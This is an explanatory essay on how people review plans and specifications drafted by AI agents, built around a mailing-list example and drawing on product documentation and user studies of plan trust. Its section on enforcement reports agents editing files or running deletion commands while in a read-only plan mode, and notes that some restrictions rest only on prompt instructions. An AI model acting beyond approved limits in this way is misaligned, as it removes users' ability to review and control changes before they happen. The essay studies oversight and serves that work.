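# Human review of plans and specifications drafted by AI agents

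## How an agent's plan or specification comes up for approval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands or querying a database, and chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. A coding agent does this inside a software project. Because such an agent can change a great deal within minutes, many products include a stage in which it only explores and writes down what it intends to do. A person then approves the document, edits it or sends it back, and the agent begins the work only after approval.

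An agent may draft a plan, which describes the steps it will take, or a specification (spec), which states what the result must do and often comes with a design and a task list. Both start from a request, which is what the person asked for in their own words. An approval gate is the point where work waits for the person's decision.

In a hypothetical case, a user at a small retailer asks an agent to remove inactive customers from the mailing list. The agent finds a database column with each customer's last login date and drafts a plan to find everyone who has not logged in for 90 days, save a copy of the list, delete those customers, and report the number of deletions. The user meant customers who had bought nothing in a year. The agent's plan would remove someone who orders by phone every month but never logs in, and keep someone who logs in every week to browse but never buys. The plan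 is coherent and the agent could carry it out without error, but the agent misread the request, because the plan's goal differs from what the user wanted. The plan does at least state the 90-day login rule, so the reader can see it. If the agent had written only "delete the inactive customers", the rule would be an unstated assumption, a premise that the plan depends on but the reader cannot see.

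The case raises two separate questions. The first is whether the user notices the 90 days. They may read the plan and miss this detail, or they may rubber-stamp the plan, approving it without the reading or understanding that approval implies. The second is what the approval does if nobody notices. The agent might reread the request during the work and see the problem, or the approved plan might replace the request as the standard for all later work, which is lock-in. An experiment on readers can answer the first question without addressing the second.

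### One plan, one approval

Plan mode is a setting in which a coding agent may explore and draft but should change nothing until the user approves. In Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in a terminal or code editor, the user turns it on by pressing Shift+Tab or typing /plan before a request, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Claude, the underlying model, reads files, runs commands to look around and writes a plan. Claude Code then shows the plan and asks how to proceed. The user can approve it and let the agent work without routine interruptions, approve it but check each edit, or keep planning and type what should change. Ctrl+G opens the plan in a text editor, where the user in the example could replace "90 days without a login" with "a year without a purchase" in a few seconds.

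The user can approve the plan by pressing Shift+Tab while the approval question is open. Elsewhere, that shortcut switches between modes. Approval ends plan mode, and the agent starts editing.

Other products vary this sequence. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent in the Cursor code editor first asks clarifying questions, then researches the project and writes a plan. The user can revise the plan in the chat or in the file before clicking a button to build it. If the result is wrong, Cursor advises users to undo the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again instead of repairing the work through further messages. In Grok Build, a terminal agent, the reviewer can comment on a single line or a range of lines, request changes, approve or quit. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, the review screen opens even if the plan is empty or the user has told the agent to proceed without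 asking in general.

People sometimes get a plan they didn't ask for. Grok Build's agent can enter plan mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous, and Cursor suggests plan mode when a request contains words typical of complex work.

The arrangement also suits work on data. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes an agent that may query a database while planning but not change its records. The agent lists its steps, typically three to eight, adds a note on how to verify the work, and waits for the user to click Build. The mailing-list task would fit this format well, but the check in the note would probably be that no customer without a recent login remains, and that check would succeed.

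Outside programming and data work, research and web agents have also used plan approval. Google's Deep Research, launched in December 2024, searches the web and writes reports. At launch, it gave the user a research plan to revise or approve before the search began. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a 2025 research prototype that operates a web browser, let the user and the agent edit a plan together and asked for separate approval before sensitive actions. In these settings, the agent may misread the scope of a report or the item to buy, and the person may have no later test or code review that could expose the mistake.

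### A chain of documents

In spec-driven development, the agent drafts several documents, and the approved specification, rather than the chat, guides its implementation. *Requirements-First Workflow* sets out the standard process in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. The user describes a feature, and Kiro writes a requirements file containing user stories (short descriptions of who wants what, and why) and acceptance criteria (the conditions the finished work must meet). The user adds missing cases and confirms the requirements. Kiro then writes a design file covering the architecture, data, error handling and testing approach. After the user confirms the design, Kiro writes a list of tasks, which the user can run one at a time or all together.

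Suppose the retailer wants the clean-up of the mailing list as a permanent feature. Kiro writes requirements in a fixed pattern, so the misreading would come out roughly like this:

> WHEN a customer has not logged in for 90 days THE SYSTEM SHALL remove the customer from the mailing list.

The sentence is clear and easy to test. Kiro's *Feature Specs* recommends the pattern because developers can turn each requirement directly into test cases. The design would then contain a query on the login dates, and the task list would include a test with a customer who last logged in 91 days ago. By the third document, the user would be checking details that all follow correctly from the wrong requirement in the first.

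Kiro's *Specs* describes a Review button that lets the user attach comments to exact passages. The user can also have Kiro analyse the requirements for contradictions, ambiguities and gaps before the design begins. That analysis might well flag the word "inactive", but there is less ambiguity to detect once the draft has turned the word into a precise rule. A user who discovers the error late can edit the requirements and have Kiro update the design and the tasks to match.

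A Kiro tutorial says that after going through the design, users can type "LGTM" ("looks good to me") to move on. Quick Spec, meant for well-understood features, asks its clarifying questions at the start and then produces all three documents without stopping for approval between them.

GitHub's Spec Kit is an open-source toolkit that adds a similar chain to other companies' coding agents. The user first writes a "constitution", a file of principles that should apply to every change, and then works through typed commands, which GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced as /specify, /plan and /tasks. With /specify, the user explains what to build and why, and the agent writes the full spec. With /plan, the user gives the technical direction and the agent writes an implementation plan, which is roughly what Kiro calls a design. With /tasks, the agent breaks the spec and plan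 into tasks. According to GitHub, each phase produces a text file that feeds the next.

A spec can be much longer than the request warrants. When Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried Spec Kit and Kiro in September 2025, Spec Kit spread one spec over eight files, and Kiro turned a small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) also observed that these tools differ in how long the spec is meant to be kept. Some teams write a spec for one task and discard it afterwards. Others keep it for later maintenance, and in the most ambitious version people edit only the spec, never the code.

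When a document is kept, people who never saw the request will later read it. Spec Kit projects keep the spec, the plan and the tasks beside the code they led to. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* describes a reviewer who wonders why a system limits files to 50 MB, opens the spec and learns that the limit came from discussions with stakeholders. A colleague who wondered about the 90 days would also find them in the spec, where they would look just as much like somebody's decision. A single plan can be kept for later readers too. In Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, the engineer stores the approved plan with the project, and the finished change is checked against it during code review.

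### What the software enforces

A product can keep an agent from editing either by blocking edits in its own code or by instructing the model not to make any, which the model will usually follow. Users cannot easily tell from the screen which method it uses.

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's implementation in December 2025 and found that plan mode consisted mostly of instructions to the model. The model could still use the tools for changing files, though Ronacher had expected them to become read-only, and he could find no enforcement beyond the prompt. The plan was an ordinary text file, which the agent apparently wrote with its normal editing tool, and the agent received repeated reminders to edit nothing else.

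Anthropic's current documentation describes a stricter rule, under which Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Ronacher works with all permissions granted, so he may have been describing such a session, or the product may have changed since he wrote. Either way, his account no longer holds as a general description of Claude Code. Anthropic's lesson for engineers omits the exception, stating that Claude "cannot edit files" before the user accepts the plan.

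An agent blocked from using its editing tool can still delete or overwrite files by running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Ishikawa (2026) reported in *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates* that in July 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug that had let plan mode run file-changing commands such as rm, which deletes files, without asking anyone. For several versions after that, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions without the bypass asked the user about every command outside a read-only list. By default, a second model now reviews these commands during planning if that model is available to the session.

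xAI is open about the same gap in Grok Build. The software rejects edits to anything except the plan file, but a shell command can still write to disk, and the restriction on editing does not extend to subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a mode that limits the agent to a subset of its tools. Cursor has had more trouble. After a user of a March 2026 version reported *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode* on the company's forum, staff called it a known issue. In another thread, *Plan mode triggers code changes*, staff conceded that the mode did not reliably keep to its read-only limits, especially in longer conversations. That pattern is what one would expect if the limit depended on the model's attention to an instruction given many messages earlier.

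Spec Kit relies largely on instructions. It installs templates, scripts and prepared prompts (Microsoft, 2025). The templates include checklists that define when each stage is done, but as Böckeler pointed out, the model interprets these checklists, so there is no guarantee that it will follow them. Spec Kit pauses between stages mainly because the user has not yet typed the next command.

These controls all apply to the agent. They don't make the person read the plan, and they don't compare it with what the person had in mind, which no software has access to. The closest instruction in the prompt that Ronacher examined told the model to make sure its plans matched the user's original request. In the mailing-list case, the model would be comparing its 90-day rule with the word "inactive", which it had already interpreted to mean that rule. The same prompt asked for a plan "concise enough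 to scan quickly" that included only the recommended approach. If the model had considered a rule based on purchases and dropped it, the user would not learn of it from the plan.

### Approving a plan and permitting a command

Approving a plan is a different decision from permitting a single command, though the two can look alike on screen. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but needs the user's permission for most edits, shell commands and network connections. Each permission prompt concerns one action and the damage it could do. In the example, the user might have to decide whether a command that deletes rows from the mailing list may run now. With a plan, the user decides on the goal and the whole course of the work. An attentive user could still find the 90 days in the deletion command, but only just before it ran, and written as a database condition.

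*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that manual review can become habitual, while granting that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The figure covers only single actions, so it doesn't measure how often people approve plans or how carefully they read them first.

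Prompts for single commands are also becoming rarer. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, where the second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks, among other things, those that go beyond the request. The user asked for customers to be deleted from the mailing list, so the second model would be unlikely to block it. Auto mode also nudges Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions. Where auto mode is available, the first option on the approval screen normally both accepts the plan and switches the session to auto mode. If the user chooses it, the plan may be the last thing they see before the agent deletes the wrong customers.

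## Why early review might catch a misread request, and why it might not

The usual argument for reviewing an agent's plan is that a document is easier to change than finished work. Anthropic's lesson on plan mode places the design review before any code exists, "when changing course is still a matter of editing a document". When a team skips the written plan, only one engineer knows the intended change until colleagues see the finished code, and by then rework is slow. In the mailing-list case, the user can correct the plan by replacing one phrase. Once the job has run, somebody has to notice that the wrong customers were removed, restore them from the saved copy and rerun the job with the right rule.

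*Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (Dex, 2025) adds that a bad line in a plan "could lead to hundreds of bad lines of code", and that a misunderstanding in the research behind the plan could lead to thousands. Dex is Dexter Horthy, whose company HumanLayer sells software for planning work with coding agents. Someone he worked with was using agents to produce 2,000-line changes every few days. Horthy could not keep reading those carefully, but he could read a well-written plan of 200 lines.

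A draft also gives the user evidence of how the agent understood the request. Horthy had Claude research a bug in BAML, a programming language, and Claude concluded that there was no bug. He read the research, threw it out and started again with more guidance, and a maintainer had approved the resulting fix by the next morning. Claude had misjudged the code, not Horthy's wishes, but reviewing a draft could reveal a misread request in the same way.

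Tane (2026), in *How I Use Claude Code*, never lets Claude write code before he has approved a written plan, which he says prevents wasted effort and keeps him in control. According to O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development*, users who give only a rough goal end up in correction loops. They look at the output, clarify what they meant, rerun the tests, find the next gap and start over. It is less clear how much time a plan saves. Horthy (2026), in *Why Software Factories Fail*, suggested that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review, but this is an unmeasured estimate from practice.

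### Objections to reviewing the plan

The agent writes its plan before it runs into most of the difficulties. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the programmer Kent Beck, who finds it "bizarre" to write a whole specification first, as if "you aren't going to learn anything during implementation" that would change it. Tornhill, in *A Blast from the Past*, likewise treats implementation as part of discovering what people want, and thinks discovery gets harder the further people remove themselves from implementation. In the example, the agent might find during the deletion that a third of the customers have no login date because they have only ever ordered by phone. That would strongly suggest that logins are the wrong measure, but the reviewer would already have approved the plan.

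The engineer Marc Brooker (2026) accepts that specifications are "invariably incomplete" but replies that in spec-driven development people iterate on the specification instead of the code. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that already works in a similar way and can draft a revised plan when a failed test reveals a deeper problem or the scope changes. But iteration protects the user only if somebody reads the later versions too, and it makes the first approval less of a safeguard. The objection from learning is also stronger for mistakes about the software than for mistakes about the goal. The agent could finish the deletion without finding anything in the database to show that the user meant purchases.

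A plan can also seem more certain than it is. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint* and concluded that polished plans can hide uncertainty about their premises. A list of steps shows what the agent intends to do, but not which steps rest on guesses. Claude Code's instructions may have made this worse, since the prompt printed in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* told the model to leave out alternatives. Kellogg (2026), in *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, complains that planning feels good while it draws the user into complexity.

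Another view is that people learn more from results than from plans. Böckeler found Spec Kit's documents repetitive and tedious, and would rather have reviewed code. Even someone who does not program can find a result easier to judge. Few people reading "90 days without a login" would think of a woman who phones in an order every month, but the retailer might recognise her name if the agent showed the first fifty it was about to delete.

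Writing an example can have the same effect. Obie Fernandez, whom Fowler quotes, built an application of nearly 13,000 lines with Claude. He insisted on starting most features with a failing test, because nobody can write a meaningful test for something they do not understand. A retailer who wrote down "a customer who ordered by phone last week stays on the list" would have a test that the 90-day plan fails.

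Horthy has partly conceded this point. HumanLayer relied on plans without reading the code for about six months, and according to ZenML's *Evolution from RPI to CRISPY* (2026), a summary of one of his talks, he said that "it did not end well" and that the company had to replace large parts of the system. The plans had grown to a thousand lines and often differed from what the agents built, so reviewers had to read both. He now recommends agreeing on a design document of about 200 lines and then reading all the code as well. Dietert, an engineer who uses HumanLayer's method, recommends plans in the slides for *Slop is a Skill Issue* because 300 lines are easier to read than thousands, but still begs the audience to read the code. If both are right, reviewing the plan makes the later code review easier but doesn't replace it, and saves less work than comparing 200 lines with 2,000 suggests.

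### Four kinds of misreading

Whether a reviewer can catch a misreading depends a good deal on how it appears in the document. Suppose the plan opens with "Remove every customer who has not logged in for 90 days." The agent has stated its wrong reading openly, so the user can notice it without technical knowledge by comparing the sentence with what they meant. They could still let it pass, because 90 days without a login is a reasonable definition of an inactive customer, even though it isn't the one they had in mind.

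The agent may instead bury its reading in detail. The plan opens with "Clean up inactive customers", continues for three pages about backups, batch sizes and logging, and contains the rule only as a condition in a database query:

> last_login < now() - interval '90 days'

To notice this, the user has to read as far as the query, understand it, and realise that this line, unlike the forty around it, determines who gets deleted. A hired programmer can read the query but may not know what the shop means by "inactive", while the shop's manager, who does know, may not be able to read it.

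If the plan contains only "delete the inactive customers", the user will read "inactive" in their own sense and approve it, even if the agent means something else. To catch the difference, they would have to ask how the agent will decide who is inactive, and they may not think to ask that about a word they chose themselves. The agent may not raise it either. Felder and colleagues cite research in which language models asked fewer clarifying questions than people do and often left vague requests unresolved.

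Some advice on reviewing plans targets such unstated assumptions. Anthropic's lesson recommends asking what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude decided against. The last question might well bring up a rule based on purchases. *Review AI plans*, guidance from the software consultancy SSW, tells reviewers to check assumptions that would materially change the work if wrong, such as whether a table or service the plan relies on exists. It adds that a search with no matches leaves the assumption unverified, because the table or service may exist under another name.

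Even a reviewer who asks the right questions may not know enough to make such checks. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that could not be carried out because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its own wiki. Another said that some restrictions existed only "in someone's head". Horthy and a colleague failed in a similar way when they spent seven hours trying to remove one set of software components from a project called parquet-java. The research was based on the false assumption that certain pieces could be moved without bringing the unwanted components along, and neither man knew the project well enough to notice the error. Horthy concluded that such work probably needs at least one expert in the code.

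A missing requirement is the hardest error to see. Suppose the plan has the right rule, a year without a purchase, but the shop also uses the mailing list to send safety recalls. Neither the request nor the plan mentions recalls. The agent has read the user's words correctly, yet its goal still differs from what the user wants. Asking the agent about its assumptions probably wouldn't help, since it never considered recalls. The reviewer has to know how the shop uses the list and think of the recalls unprompted, and the only person who knows about them may be a colleague who never sees the plan.

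Software teams used to find many such gaps by accident, according to the O'Reilly article, which Stack Overflow (2026) republished. A reviewer noticed an unusual case, a tester tried a path that nobody had described, or a senior engineer kept half the real requirements in their head and explained them one meeting at a time. When an agent goes straight from an approved plan to a finished result, people have fewer chances to find gaps in these ways.

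### Consistency and intent

A reviewer can check much of a plan from its text alone, such as whether two requirements contradict each other, whether each has a test, and whether the tasks cover the whole design. Another program can do much of this too. The 90-day plan would pass these checks. It would also meet the standard in Anthropic's lesson, which has the engineer revise the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. That standard is sensible for completeness, but a colleague who followed this plan would still delete the wrong customers.

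The documents cannot settle what the requester meant, because the request itself contains the word that the agent misread. A person has to decide whether the result matches the real goal, or "becomes the oracle", as the O'Reilly article puts it, so the choice of reviewer matters. In Anthropic's lesson, higher-risk changes go to a tech lead or an architect, who can probably judge the danger to the system better than the requester can, but who may never have heard what the retailer means by "inactive".

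The retailer may not know either. They may have typed "inactive customers" without deciding whether that includes people who browse every week but never buy, and may settle the question only when they read the draft. The draft helps here because it lets them decide before the deletion. But 90 days is the only figure in the draft, and a retailer with no firm view may simply adopt it, which makes it hard to say whether the agent misread the request.

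When a request states its purpose, the reviewer has more to compare the plan with. In Heavybit's podcast interview *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy said that HumanLayer tries to give as many specs as possible a business metric that would show whether the feature worked. If the retailer had explained that they wanted to stop paying for emails to people who never buy, a careful reader could have seen from the documents alone that logins were a poor measure.

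### Reviewing a system that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar difficulty in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Companies installed automatic control because it did the job better than the operators, then asked the operators to monitor whether it was working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the computer took more factors into account than a person could, and did so faster. Operators could not check its decisions one by one and could only judge whether they seemed "acceptable".

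Citing earlier studies, Bainbridge also wrote that even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. She added that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers could make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

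A plan is easier to check than a control panel in some respects. The text doesn't change while the user reads it, the agent waits, and the user knows better than the agent what "inactive" should mean. The technical parts of a plan are closer to Bainbridge's impossible task. For example, the user may have left the agent to decide whether the deletion will slow down the shop's website because they could not judge it themselves. Both kinds of content arrive in one document, so someone who has spent two pages asking only whether things seem acceptable may read the rule about logins the same way.

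A good record probably makes users less alert to mistakes in plans, too. A user whose last thirty plans were fine has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a plan based on a misread request doesn't, because it leads to finished work that passes its own tests.

People also tend to accept automated advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Felder and colleagues summarise studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct, though showing sources could help them tell good recommendations from bad. A plan partly explains what the agent proposes to do, so it may also make people more likely to accept the proposal, right or wrong. Experimenters have since measured how far people trust plausible but flawed plans.

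### An illustrative cost model

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate from data. Let m be the chance that the agent has misread the request, and d the chance that the reviewer catches a misreading. S is the number of minutes saved by catching it early, and R is the number of minutes the review takes. A is the extra cost, in minutes, when a misreading gets through and the approval weakens later checks. Then, per plan:

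> net benefit = m·d·S − R − m(1 − d)·A

The first term is the expected saving. The last term is a loss that applies only when the agent has misread the request and the reviewer has missed the error. One practitioner Felder interviewed barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the change in the plan, which shows how this loss could arise.

In all four cases below, the agent misreads one request in four (m = 0.25) and the review takes eight minutes (R = 8).

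| Case | d | S | A | Net benefit in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer | 0.6 | 120 | 0 | +10 |
| Inattentive reviewer | 0.1 | 120 | 0 | −5 |
| Inattentive reviewer, weaker later checks | 0.1 | 120 | 30 | about −12 |
| Attentive reviewer, cheap correction | 0.6 | 20 | 0 | −5 |

In the first case, the review takes eight minutes and has an expected saving of 0.25 × 0.6 × 120 = 18 minutes. With S at 120 and A at 0, the reviewer has to catch about 27% of misreadings for the review to save as much time as it takes. If A is 30, that rises to about 41%.

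The formula treats R and d as separate, although a reviewer who reads faster will usually catch less. A one-minute skim that catches one misreading in ten still saves two minutes overall if A is 0, but loses almost five if A is 30. So a quick glance at a plan can be worthwhile, but only for someone who then checks the result as carefully as if they had never seen the plan. In practice, d also varies with the type of mistake. The same reviewer might catch most misreadings that the plan states openly but almost no missing requirements. The formula also leaves out other effects of planning, such as improving the agent's work and letting colleagues know what is going to change.

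Faster agents lower S, because redoing the work takes less time. In the Heavybit interview, Horthy said an agent now often needs 10 or 20 minutes for a task that used to take a person hours or days. If the user can see the mistake at a glance when the work is done, S falls towards those minutes, as in the last row of the table. If they discover it only after hours of reading code, most of S is their own time, and a faster agent does little to reduce it. Horthy says reviewing a substantial change still takes hours or days.

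Better agents should also misread fewer requests, which lowers m. In the February 2026 Light Cone episode *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, an interviewer asked whether the model might work things out without such explicit prompting within six months, and Cherny answered, "Maybe in a month." Claude Code still has plan mode, but Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to skip it if they could describe the change in one sentence. It recommends planning when the user is unsure of the approach or does not know the code, or when the change affects several files. In those cases m and S are both likely to be higher, though d may also be lower if the user does not know the code.

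Irreversible actions raise S. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers approve agents' actions, proposes checkpoints and rollback so that developers can undo unwanted effects instead of catching every problem beforehand. The saved copy in the mailing-list plan makes the deletion reversible. But if the agent were also going to email each customer to confirm their removal, the copy could not undo those emails. If repairing the damage would take 1,000 minutes of apologies and phone calls, even eight minutes of inattentive review would bring an expected gain of 17 minutes, as long as A stayed at 0.

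## Experiments on people judging an agent's plan

The cost model depends heavily on d, the chance that a reviewer catches a misreading, but its table uses invented values. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people trust an agent's plan when it is sound and distrust it when it is flawed, which is close to d.

The analysis covered answers from 248 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant worked through six everyday requests with an agent: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. For each request, the agent had a plan of numbered steps. It then turned each main step into a single action, such as a call to a booking service. The actions were simulated, so no real money moved.

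The experiment had a two-by-two design. Of the 248 participants, 121 could edit the plan before execution and 127 could not. About half of each set then supervised the execution, approving or correcting one action at a time, and the rest only received the result. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, reserving 5 for plans that covered everything in the request with all the necessary details. Participants said yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. Each answer then counted as calibrated trust or not:

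> calibrated trust = 1 if the participant trusted a plan scored 5, or distrusted a plan scored 4 or lower; otherwise 0

Three of the initial plans scored 5. The other three scored 2 or 3.

### Trust that barely followed quality

Participants mostly trusted whatever plan they saw, whether it was sound or flawed. In each group, 75% to 97% of them showed calibrated trust on the sound plans, but only 3% to 27% did on the flawed ones. The average score was 0.50, which is what someone would get by trusting all six plans without reading them.

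This is clearest in the two groups that could not edit, because everyone in them judged the same six plans. On average, 87% of these participants trusted a sound plan, and the same share trusted a flawed one. Distrust of a flawed plan is therefore not evidence that a participant had found the flaw. Across all groups, trust in a plan had a correlation of only 0.06 with its quality, and a stronger correlation of −0.29 with how risky the participant thought it was to rely on the agent for that task. Experience with language models made almost no difference to calibration at the planning stage.

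People did much better in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study with 30 participants. The tasks were puzzles in which a robot with two grippers must carry balls to the correct rooms. Participants saw the starting position, the goal and a plan, and decided whether to accept the plan. Half of the plans from GPT-4o, a language model, were wrong, and participants judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 correctly, or 76%. They averaged 1.76 out of 2 with plans from a conventional search program that was always right, but in such a small study that difference could be due to chance.

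The goal in these puzzles was exact, complete and shown on the screen, and a patient reader could follow the ten or so steps to see where every ball ended up. "Remove inactive customers" doesn't give a reviewer such an exact goal to check a plan against. Chen and colleagues also told participants after most puzzles whether the plan had been right, and participants' trust reflected each planner's record. After this feedback, trust on a seven-point scale rose from 5.7 to 6.3 for the search program and stayed near 4 for GPT-4o. A retailer who approves the 90-day plan may not learn of the mistake for weeks, until the customer who orders by phone asks why the emails have stopped.

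### Flaws that the request could not reveal

The flawed plans in He and colleagues' experiment reflected the users' requests accurately but had errors in their steps. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both transactions under one main step. Because the agent performed only one action per main step, it would make the purchase and skip the sale. The tutorial had covered this rule, and participants were supposed to split the step in two. The credit card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number. The TV repair plan ended with a step for notifying the user, which matched none of the agent's available actions, so participants should have deleted it.

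These are faults of format or missing detail. A participant who carefully compared the plan with the request would have found little wrong. To see the problem, they had to think about how the agent would turn the text into actions, which is closer to debugging than to checking whether the agent had understood the request.

The scores also imperfectly predicted how the execution went. The table shows results for the group that neither edited the plans nor supervised the execution.

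| Task | Plan score | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Participants were asked about the outcome, and most of those who trusted the credit card plan were right about it, although they count as miscalibrated under the formula. Those who trusted the Japan plan count as calibrated, even though the agent nearly always went on to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Overall, 87% of the answers in this group expressed trust and 54% of the executions succeeded, so people trusted the agent too much. But the very low figures for the flawed plans are partly a result of the scoring method.

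The flight task shows what this kind of scoring leaves out. The user says they have an important meeting next Wednesday, then asks for a morning flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow and a return flight tomorrow night. If the meeting is in Amsterdam, the user will probably be home days before it starts. The meeting may be in London and unrelated to the trip, or the user may have got the date wrong, so a human assistant would ask before buying the tickets.

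The agent's plan books both flights for tomorrow, as the request literally says, and it scored 5. Participants who distrusted the plan because of the dates counted as miscalibrated. Between 10% and 18% of each group were miscalibrated on this task, and some of them may have been the study's most attentive readers. The request came from a dataset of test tasks, so there was no author to ask what it meant. The alarm task has a similar problem. The user wants to move Thursday's 7:30 morning alarm to "8:00 in the evening", and a plan that follows this literally is correct.

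The experiment measured agreement with an expert who interpreted the request literally, so it could not credit participants for noticing that a plan might not be what the user wanted. To use the same method in the mailing-list case, researchers would have to settle on a correct definition of "inactive" before scoring participants.

### Taking part in the planning

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, which suggests that these results weren't simply due to participants clicking through passively. Together they used the buttons for adding, deleting and splitting steps 703 times, or about once per plan, and they could also retype the text. This doesn't prove that they read all six plans carefully.

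Editing the plans did not improve participants' judgement. Average calibrated trust was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. The plans became slightly worse, with an average score of 3.6 or 3.7 after editing compared with 3.8 for the originals. Some of that decline came from the scoring scale, because no edit could raise a plan that already had the top score. All three sound plans lost points. The alarm plan declined most, and its execution succeeded in 75% and 82% of cases in the two editing groups, compared with 95% and 89% in the others. He and colleagues don't report what people changed. Some participants may have introduced mistakes, and others may have tried to correct the strange evening alarm.

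Editing did help with the currency plan. Its average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other, and the agent completed both transactions for 10% and 13% of participants instead of none. Roughly one person in nine repaired a fault whose cause the tutorial had covered, which is the closest the study comes to a real detection rate.

Participants who edited plans also found the work more mentally demanding and felt less confident about the planning. The calibration figures give no sign that they were less confident specifically about flawed plans, where lower confidence might have been useful. One participant wrote of the plans, "I do not find any space for improvement." Another mostly left them alone because "they looked fine", and would have preferred to plan, test, observe the result and return to the plan.

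In one part of their study, Chen and colleagues tested a lighter form of involvement, in which participants chose which of two lines GPT-4o should start rewriting from, then judged the new version. They got 69% right, compared with 76% for plans they had not helped revise, and their trust was somewhat higher, at 4.45 compared with 3.85. With 30 participants, neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected. If so, a user who sends back a plan with a comment might read the second version less critically than the first, but only a larger study could show that.

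Supervising the execution clearly improved results in one case, the Japan trip, where the plan was sound but the agent then chose the wrong itinerary. The share of correct results rose from 6% to 23% among people who had not edited the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could edit it. Participants who supervised could see which itinerary the agent was about to select, which fits the view that a concrete result is easier to judge than a plan. Even with supervision, more than three-quarters of the trips came out wrong.

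These numbers may not carry over to current products. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from ChatGPT's early days. Today's agents would probably not bundle two transactions into a step that allows only one, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to see because the plans around them are better. The participants were also checking somebody else's request, for a bonus of five pence per good plan and correct result. A retailer might catch more mistakes, because they know what "inactive" was supposed to mean and will have to deal with the angry customers. On the other hand, the experiment asked participants after each plan whether they trusted it, which might have prompted a second look, and a retailer wouldn't normally be asked that at work.

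### What makes a plan look good

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared the plans people prefer with the plans that help them. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 questions, some of them school mathematics problems and the others trivia questions that require several facts. The 126 participants first chose the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to work through it step by step, using a calculator or a search engine. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

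Strong participants may succeed with a poor plan, so average success rates would be misleading. The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of an item from the skill of the person attempting it. In simplified form, their model of accuracy is:

> P(correct answer) = sigmoid(γ(θ − β))

Here, θ is the participant's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with a particular plan, and γ is how sharply the item separates strong participants from weak ones. The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. A similar equation models the time taken for correct answers. The more helpful of the two plans for a question is the one with the lower β.

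The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. Individual taste doesn't explain this, because participants generally did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. GPT-4o was slightly better overall as a judge, at 59% and 56%. Having a GPT-4o agent carry out both plans and picking the one that worked better for it gave 57% and 63%, so at least for trivia, a machine trial predicted the more helpful plan better than people's preferences did.

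People liked short plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Such features predicted their preferences to some extent but barely predicted which plan would help, except that shorter plans had a modest advantage in trivia. A reviewer who prefers familiar words could choose a plan that says only "delete the inactive customers" over one that states the 90-day rule.

Balepur and colleagues also examined the 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan told people to look up his "major films" and the other his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the livelier wording, which sent five of them to an irrelevant page. In one mathematics problem, every participant chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with a needless instruction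 to round the result. Other flaws appeared only when someone carried out the plan, such as a search that looked reasonable but returned the wrong page.

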